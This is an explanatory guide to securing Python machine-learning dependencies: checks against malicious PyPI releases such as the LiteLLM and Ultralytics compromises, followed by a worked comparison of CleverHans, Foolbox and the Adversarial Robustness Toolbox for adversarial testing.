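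### Checks on the release itself

A developer can check whether a particular release came from the project's usual build system, whether it matches the code in the repository, and whether it has been public for a few days. The developer can also set the installer to accept only files the team has already approved. The table shows how each of these four checks would probably have worked in the five attacks.

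| Attack | Proof of the usual build system | Match with the repository | Three-day wait | Earlier list of approved files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | No, unless the tool knew whom to expect | Only if someone checked torchtriton too | Only until 28 December | Yes, but impractical for daily builds |
| Ultralytics, 2024 | Only for uploads with the token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No, because the project had not adopted it | Probably | Yes | Yes |
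| LiteLLM, October 2026 | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| agent-framework, 2026 | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Proof of where a release came from

Trusted publishing is PyPI's replacement for long-lived publishing tokens. Maintainers tell PyPI which repository and automated workflow may publish their package. When the workflow runs, the build service, usually GitHub's, confirms the workflow's identity to PyPI, which then issues a token that soon expires. An attacker therefore has no permanent token to steal and use months later.

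A provenance attestation is the kind of provenance record that the rebuilding experiment examined. The workflow calculates the package's checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs a statement linking that checksum to the repository and workflow, and PyPI publishes the statement beside the package. Checking it takes three steps:

1. Verify the signature on the statement.
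2. Calculate the checksum of the downloaded file and compare it with the one in the statement.
3. Compare the repository and workflow with those the library normally uses.

The third step is essential because an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a package built in their own repository. The person who uploaded the fake torchtriton could have done this if PyPI had offered attestations in 2022.

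LiteLLM adopted trusted publishing only after March. If its maintainers had adopted it earlier and deleted their old tokens, the attackers would have needed another way in, which they found in October. The official release system built and signed the malicious October version, as KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) points out, so the signature gave no warning. An attestation proves which build system produced a file, but not that the maintainers controlled that system.

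Ultralytics had moved to trusted publishing too, but an old token still worked. Versions uploaded with that token could not carry valid attestations, but versions released through the hijacked workflow could, so a user who required an attestation would have avoided only some of the bad versions. The attestations did later help investigators work out what had happened.

A missing attestation means little for most libraries, since few PyPI packages have one. It is much more suspicious if all of a library's earlier releases had them. Read found signs that someone had uploaded the first malicious agent-framework version directly to PyPI, but doesn't mention whether earlier versions had attestations, so it is unclear whether users could have noticed that one was missing.

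### Comparing the package with the repository

A user noticed that Ultralytics' package differed from its repository, which was one of the best warnings in these cases. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* also highlights such mismatches in its account of LiteLLM's March attack. In October, the attackers made the release system take its code from a malicious repository, so comparing the release with LiteLLM's normal repository should have revealed the difference.

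A full comparison is hard to automate, as the rebuilding experiment showed. For a large machine-learning library, a mismatch is much more likely to come from a harmless difference in build tools than from an attack.

Simpler comparisons produce fewer false alarms. The first malicious version of the agent framework had no matching tag, the label that marks a release in the repository. The maintainers normally published two kinds of file and released the framework's core package under the same version number, but this time there was one file and no new core package. A program could compare each new release of a project with its past releases to find such differences.

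These simpler checks work best against an attacker who has only a publishing token. An attacker who fully controls the repository, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, can add a convincing tag and publish all the usual files.

### Waiting a few days

A waiting period makes the installer ignore any version that has been public for less than a set time. Both pip and uv, another popular Python installer, have settings for this, and PyPI's example is three days. During a malicious release's first hours, the installer installs the previous version instead.

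This would have blocked every malicious release in the table except torchtriton. A one-day wait would have been enough for the three attacks of 2026, the longest of which lasted two and a half hours. For torchtriton, a three-day wait would have stopped protecting users on 28 December, while a seven-day wait would have covered the whole attack. But people use nightly builds because they want the newest code, so they are unlikely to wait a week.

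A waiting period gives security researchers time to find malware before most users install it. Researchers regularly scan new PyPI packages, and one company was already studying the first bad agent-framework version before the second appeared. But users discovered the Ultralytics attack and LiteLLM's March attack when their computers misbehaved, and if everyone had waited three days, those reports would have come three days later. A wait also does little against malware that scanners miss and that shows no symptoms for a week.

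The short lifetimes of these attacks may also make waiting before installing a new release look more effective than it is. People find easily noticed malware first, so a list of known attacks will contain many that lasted only hours. No practical waiting period would stop a malicious release that went unnoticed on PyPI for a year.

### Pinned versions with checksums

A team that pins its dependencies doesn't receive a new release until someone changes the pin. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March had no pin and fetched the latest version. The rest avoided the malware without anyone having to notice the attack.

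Pinning only direct dependencies doesn't protect a team if LiteLLM arrives as a transitive dependency. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed one of the malicious versions. Library developers have a good reason to allow a range of versions, because two libraries that pin different versions of the same dependency can't be installed together. The team building the final application therefore has to pin every dependency, including the transitive ones.

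A lock file lists the exact version and checksum of every direct and transitive dependency. The installer calculates the checksum of each file it downloads and stops if the result isn't on the list. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records only names and versions, so its output doesn't provide this protection.

The checksum matters because a version number doesn't guarantee a particular file. Until July 2026, an attacker with a project's publishing token could add a new file to a years-old release, and someone who had pinned that version might have downloaded it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson of PyPI, quoted by Willison, knew of no case where an attacker had done this. A checksum also protects against a different package with the same name, as in the torchtriton case.

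A lock file preserves whatever the team approved, including a mistake. A lock file updated during the LiteLLM attack would have recorded the malicious version's checksum as correct. PyPI removed the package, but copies can remain in a company's own package store or on its build machines. For agent-framework, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026) advised affected users to rebuild from a clean system and replace every password and key within the malware's reach. This advice applied even if their program never used the library, because the malware ran whenever Python started.

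Locking Python packages also leaves other downloads unprotected. LiteLLM's infected Docker images in October included those labelled "latest" and "main-stable", so a company that used either label could have received the malware even if it had locked every Python package. Teams can pin Docker images by checksum in the same way.

### When a security fix can't wait

A waiting period delays good releases as well as bad ones. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits* warns that attacks can now begin within hours of a fix. A team that always waits three days would therefore be exposed at the most dangerous time. If the team uses a lock file and nobody is responsible for updating it, the exposure could last for years.

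Most teams can avoid this with an exception for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two bots that propose dependency updates, skip the waiting period by default when an update fixes a known vulnerability. Suppose a team receives 200 updates a year, four of them urgent fixes. Waiting three days for every update would add 12 days of exposure to published flaws in total. Exempting the four urgent fixes avoids that added exposure while keeping the wait for the other 98% of updates.

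The exception depends on a published advisory. If maintainers fix a serious flaw without announcing it, the bot will treat the release as routine and wait. An attacker could also try publishing a malicious release soon after a genuine fix, when users are updating quickly.

To limit that risk, a team can install the exact version named in the advisory instead of "the latest", and change nothing else in the lock file. Before installing it, the team should check that the release has a matching tag and, if the library normally provides one, a valid attestation. These checks take minutes and would probably have exposed the agent-framework attack, but they might not have exposed LiteLLM's October release. A team that can't wait should therefore try the fix first on a machine that holds no valuable keys.

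Some machine-learning teams can't upgrade right away, even for an urgent fix. If the flaw affects only one feature, such as loading model files from strangers, they can turn that feature off, which makes the old version safer to use while they test the new one.

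## How would a team compare real libraries before adopting one?

Checking every signal for every candidate would take days, so a team should start with quick checks that can rule a library out. Suppose a team wants to know how easily an attacker could fool its image classifier. It needs a library for adversarial testing, which means making small changes to a model's inputs and checking whether its answers change. The candidates are CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

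The right choice depends on what the team will use the library for, such as reproducing an old paper, auditing its model once a year, or automatically testing every new version of the model before release.

### What the public figures show

Most of the figures below come from Owotogbe and colleagues, who collected them on 21 January 2026 for their study of robustness tools. The release dates come from Snyk's *cleverhans* page, PyUp, and pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. ART's download figures also come from that pepy.tech page, and the other download figures come from Ecosyste.ms, which collects statistics on open-source projects.

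| | CleverHans | Foolbox | ART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 6,402 | 2,936 | 5,784 |
| Stars gained in 2025 | 221 | 151 | 837 |
| Commits | 3,203 | 1,711 | 13,057 |
| Contributors | 108 | 32 | 109 |
| Mean time to close an issue | 80 days | 149 days | 173 days |
| Year of last commit | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Status in January 2026 | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Attacks and defences included | 18 and 1 | 55 and 0 | 74 and 37 |
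| Latest release | 4.0.0, July 2021 | 3.3.4, March 2024 | 1.20.1, July 2025 |
| Downloads in a month | 1,707 | 13,827 | 27,716 |

CleverHans has the most stars and the shortest time to close an issue, but neither figure is strong evidence of its present state. About half of its stars date from before 2019. The issue times cover only closed issues and differ greatly from those on Ecosyste.ms, which lists averages of over a year for CleverHans and 12 months for Foolbox. Those averages cover only 58 and 77 issues respectively, probably far fewer than the projects have had.

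In the study's yearly data, ART has no merged pull requests, although 285 closed in 2020 alone. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that the merges are missing from the data they extracted. A team that compared the three projects by merged pull requests would therefore reject ART, the busiest of them.

Even the "active" label may be out of date. According to OpenTrain, a site that rates the code behind AI papers, ART's last push was on 12 December 2025, 40 days before the study's data collection. Without another commit, ART would have become inactive under the same 180-day rule around 10 June 2026. Foolbox received a push nine days before ART's, yet Ecosyste.ms counted no commits to it in the year before June 2026. The push probably went to a side branch, which commit counts usually ignore.

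### Ruling out clear failures

The team first spends a few minutes on each library, checking for an archived repository, a notice that development has ended, an unsuitable licence, missing support for the team's framework, or an unfixed flaw that an attacker could reach. All three libraries have the permissive MIT licence, and none was archived in January 2026. The lack of an end notice is weak evidence that a library is maintained, since the CleverHans README still describes the library as "under continual development".

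Framework support is less clear. The CleverHans developers list Python 3.6, PyTorch 1.7 and TensorFlow 2.4 as the versions they test with. At the start of December 2026, the latest *Foolbox* release on PyPI was still 3.3.4, and its page listed PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3. PyTorch had reached version 2.14 by September. Foolbox's developers expect newer versions to work in general, so the old version numbers are a reason to test Foolbox rather than reject it.

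The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) dropped support for MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow in release 1.20.0, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, but ART's documentation still lists MXNet as a supported framework. A team with an MXNet model would need an older release, and could learn this quickly from the release notes instead of running into an error later.

ART is also the only one of the three with known vulnerabilities. Snyk listed none for CleverHans in January 2025, and PyUp listed none for Foolbox in May 2024, though perhaps nobody had searched either library carefully. ART's three flaws affect versions up to 1.20.1 and could let an attacker run code. All three are in the component that runs ART on Kubeflow, a system for managing machine-learning jobs on a cluster:

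- The component loads model files without PyTorch's restricted mode (NVD's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026)).
- It passes two command-line settings to eval, a Python function that runs text as code (NVD's *CVE-2026-31230 Detail*).
- It does the same with the names of the loss function and optimiser, which control how a model learns (NVD's *CVE-2026-31228 Detail*).

On its *CVE-2026-31230* page, Red Hat scores the command-line flaw at 8.8, assuming the attacker needs a basic account. In its entry for the same flaw, GitHub assumes the attacker needs no account, which would raise the score to 9.8. Neither score matters much to a team that doesn't use the Kubeflow component. A team that does can follow Red Hat's advice to let only trusted people create or change its jobs.

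None of the three libraries fails outright at this stage, unless the team needs MXNet or has to expose the Kubeflow component to strangers.

### Looking at recent bugs and fixes

Next, the team can read about ten recent bug reports to see what the maintainers did. Ecosyste.ms recorded no new issues for CleverHans or Foolbox in its latest year of data, so there is almost nothing to read for either. The software may work well, or people may have stopped expecting an answer. Foolbox's downloads suggest that people still use it, although many downloads may be automatic. The team can check whether anyone replied to the last few questions users asked.

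A team can judge ART's maintainers partly by how they handle the three vulnerabilities, which became public on 12 May 2026. In June, pepy.tech still listed 1.20.1 as the latest version. On 5 July, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31230 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) entry still had the status "NEW" and listed no fixed version. Red Hat may not have updated the entry, so the team should check ART's repository for a commit that removes the calls to eval, then check whether a release includes it.

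If no fix exists, the maintainers have left a serious, public and fairly simple problem unfixed for months. This matters even to a team that never uses Kubeflow, because the maintainers might do the same with a problem that does affect the team.

### Running the team's own tests

Testing each remaining library takes perhaps a day. The team installs the library in an isolated container that holds no passwords or keys, using the exact versions of Python and PyTorch that the team's model uses. The team then runs the library's own tests, followed by a few tests with known answers.

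Tests with known answers are especially important for adversarial testing. If the library calculates an attack incorrectly, fewer altered images fool the model, so the model looks safer than it is and the team gets no error message.

A very simple model has an exact answer to test against. Suppose it multiplies three inputs by 2, −1 and 1, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the total is:

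2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8

Let ε be the most that an attacker may change each input. The best attack lowers the first and third inputs by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the total by:

2ε + ε + ε = 4ε

The answer changes once 4ε is greater than 0.8, which means ε is greater than 0.2, so a working attack should fail at ε = 0.19 and succeed at ε = 0.21. If it succeeds at 0.19, the library allows larger changes than it should, and if it fails at 0.21, the library misses the best attack.

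The team should also try the attack on its real model, because this test doesn't show that the attack works on a large neural network. The example in Foolbox's documentation runs an attack with eight values of ε from 0 to 1. At ε = 0, the model's accuracy should be the same as without an attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 1 lets the attacker replace the whole image, so a good attack should nearly always succeed. If the model still seems robust at ε = 1, the test setup probably has a fault.

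Finally, the team can run the same attack with the same settings in ART and Foolbox. A large difference in the results means that at least one library is wrong or that their settings have different meanings. Foolbox relies on the EagerPy package to work with several frameworks, so the team should check that EagerPy works with the team's version of PyTorch.

### Estimating the cost of replacement

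Even a library that passes every test may need replacing later. The team can make this easier by writing an adapter, a small piece of its own code through which the rest of its software calls the library. To change libraries, the team then only has to rewrite the adapter and repeat the tests.

Suppose replacing ART would take 15 days without an adapter and 4 days with one, and the adapter takes 2 days to write. If p is the chance that the team will have to replace ART, the adapter saves time on average when:

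15p > 2 + 4p

p > 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 18%

By the study's estimate, only about 30% of robustness tools were still active at five years old. An inactive tool doesn't always have to be replaced, but an adapter is worth writing if the chance of replacement exceeds 18%, so it is probably worthwhile for a check that the team plans to run for years. For a one-off experiment, it would be wasted work.

### How the purpose changes the ranking

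| Purpose | First choice | Role of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an old paper that used CleverHans | CleverHans, in the paper's version | Not needed |
| Audit a model once a year | ART | Foolbox as a second opinion |
| Test every new model automatically | ART, without the Kubeflow component | Foolbox as a tested replacement |

For the old paper, recent maintenance hardly matters and could even be a problem, because a corrected attack might give different results. The CleverHans developers recommend using the version that the earlier publication used, and they still keep the TensorFlow 1 code in a separate folder. The team should run the old code in a container with the old versions of Python and TensorFlow, away from sensitive data.

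A team that runs a yearly audit benefits more from a wide choice of attacks than from fast support. ART has the most attacks, though its 74 include some on other kinds of model that the team may not need. Foolbox's age is a smaller drawback here because the team can repeat its compatibility tests before each audit. Using both libraries also makes a broken attack easier to notice.

An automatic check is the hardest case because PyTorch has a new release about every two months, and a failure could delay the team's own release. ART is the best candidate because it has the most recent release and by far the most development behind it, but its development has been slow in 2026, so the team must be ready to repair it or switch to Foolbox. If the team needs only one simple attack, it could write that attack itself in a few lines of PyTorch and check it with the same known-answer tests.

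### Which published thresholds rest on evidence?

OpenSSF's *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025) contains 36 checks. The first is whether the team can avoid adding a dependency, which is a sensible start because it could make the other 35 unnecessary. The last is running the software's own tests. That is too late for a machine-learning library, because tests are the main defence against wrong results and few of the earlier checks deal with wrong results.

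Equinor's *Security Screening Open Source packages*, guidance from the Norwegian energy company, is shorter and also puts isolated testing after a review of public signals. Some of the advice in the two guides has much better support than the rest:

| Advice | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity within 12 months | Both | Weak support for the exact limit |
| Release within 12 months | Both | None from the studies in the earlier sections |
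| More than one maintainer | Both | Moderate support |
| Stars are a weak signal | Equinor | Good support |
| Wait about a week for routine updates | Equinor | Support from a few known attacks |

Long gaps in activity are a bad sign, but no study has shown that 12 months is the right limit. Most of the finished, stalled or deprecated projects in the survey by Coelho and colleagues would have met it. There is even less evidence for the limit on time between releases, and even a project as popular as React has exceeded that limit.

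The 12-month limit can also remove every candidate. CleverHans and Foolbox fail it on both commits and releases. ART passed in June 2026 but would have failed on releases from 7 July without a new version. The team would then have to choose a library that fails the limit or write its own. The limit is therefore more useful for flagging libraries to investigate than for rejecting them.

The preference for several maintainers has better support. *MALTA* (2026), a paper on measuring maintenance, describes dependence on a few developers (a low "truck factor") as a significant predictor of abandonment. But nothing suggests that two maintainers are enough, and several core developers can leave together. Equinor's one-week wait would have protected users from all five attacks on AI software described earlier, though any such list would omit attacks that nobody noticed for months.

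Government guidance differs on how strictly to judge a project's past problems. ANSSI's *How to Select an Open-Source Software* (2025), from France's cybersecurity agency, treats vulnerabilities as normal over a project's life and recommends checking how long the maintainers take to correct critical ones. By that standard, ART's three flaws matter less than the time taken to fix them. Digg's *Using open source*, from Sweden's agency for digital government, forbids abandoned or archived projects. This makes sense for a public service that must run for years, but it could also rule out CleverHans for a researcher who needs an old version to reproduce an old paper.

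### What to monitor after adoption

An update bot can't show that a library has lost its maintainers. If the team uses CleverHans 4.0.0, the bot will find no newer version and report nothing, just as it would for a maintained library that is up to date.

Vulnerability alerts have gaps too. In May 2026, the GitHub Advisory Database entry *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) thru 1.20.1* (2026) rated the command-line flaw critical, but GitHub hadn't reviewed the entry and it didn't name a package. GitHub says Dependabot doesn't create alerts for unreviewed advisories, so a team that relied on Dependabot alone would have received no alert at that point. About four weeks later, OpenTrain still reported no obvious maintenance risks for ART.

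The team should therefore give one person responsibility for a short list of checks:

- Search a second vulnerability database for the library's full name each month.
- Repeat the known-answer tests before every upgrade of PyTorch or Python.
- Look for archive notices and changes of maintainer every few months.
- Review any new release from a library that has been quiet for years before installing it.

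The last check guards against an attacker buying or taking over an abandoned package, which Equinor lists as a type of attack. Foolbox had gone almost three years without a release by December 2026. If a new version suddenly appears, the team should find out who published it and what changed, even though the release may be welcome.

Owotogbe and colleagues also recommend that teams record the exact version or commit of the tool behind each robustness result, along with the framework version, the settings and the tool's maintenance status at the time. These records are particularly useful for a yearly audit. If the model seems more robust in 2027 than in 2026, the team can use them to check whether the model improved or the attack stopped working properly.

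### When the maintainers leave

*An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes a study in which Miller and colleagues found that abandonment was common among widely used npm libraries and directly exposed hundreds of thousands of projects. Most of these projects never removed or replaced the abandoned library. Projects were more likely to act if they had more mature management or if the dependency's end had been publicly announced.

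These results come from JavaScript, but announcements probably matter in machine learning too. CleverHans has had no such announcement, and Ecosyste.ms still lists 134 repositories that depend on it. Some of their owners may not realise that development has stopped, while others may be keeping it for old experiments.

An abandoned library can be harmless in one project and urgent to replace in another. *MALTA* describes later work in which Miller and colleagues interviewed 22 open-source maintainers about what makes the loss of a dependency serious. They then built Abandabot-Predict, which uses a language model to predict how much a particular abandonment would affect a particular project, and evaluated it with 124 maintainers. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (2024) also cites interviews in which Miller and colleagues asked users of abandoned projects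 how they coped.

How the team with the automatic check responded to ART's abandonment would depend on what had gone wrong. If the tests still pass and no attacker can reach a known flaw, the team can keep the current version, save its own copy of the package and check again at the next PyTorch upgrade. If one small change, such as removing a call to eval, would solve the problem, the team can make it in its own copy. Digg warns that in-house copies make security updates harder to install, but this matters less when no more updates are coming.

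If repairs would take longer than the four days needed to switch, the team should move to Foolbox. It can prepare by running Foolbox through the adapter once or twice a year to check that it still works. The team should also agree in advance on what would trigger the switch, such as a failed test on a new PyTorch version with no fix after 60 days, because otherwise it could easily keep waiting for a release that never comes.
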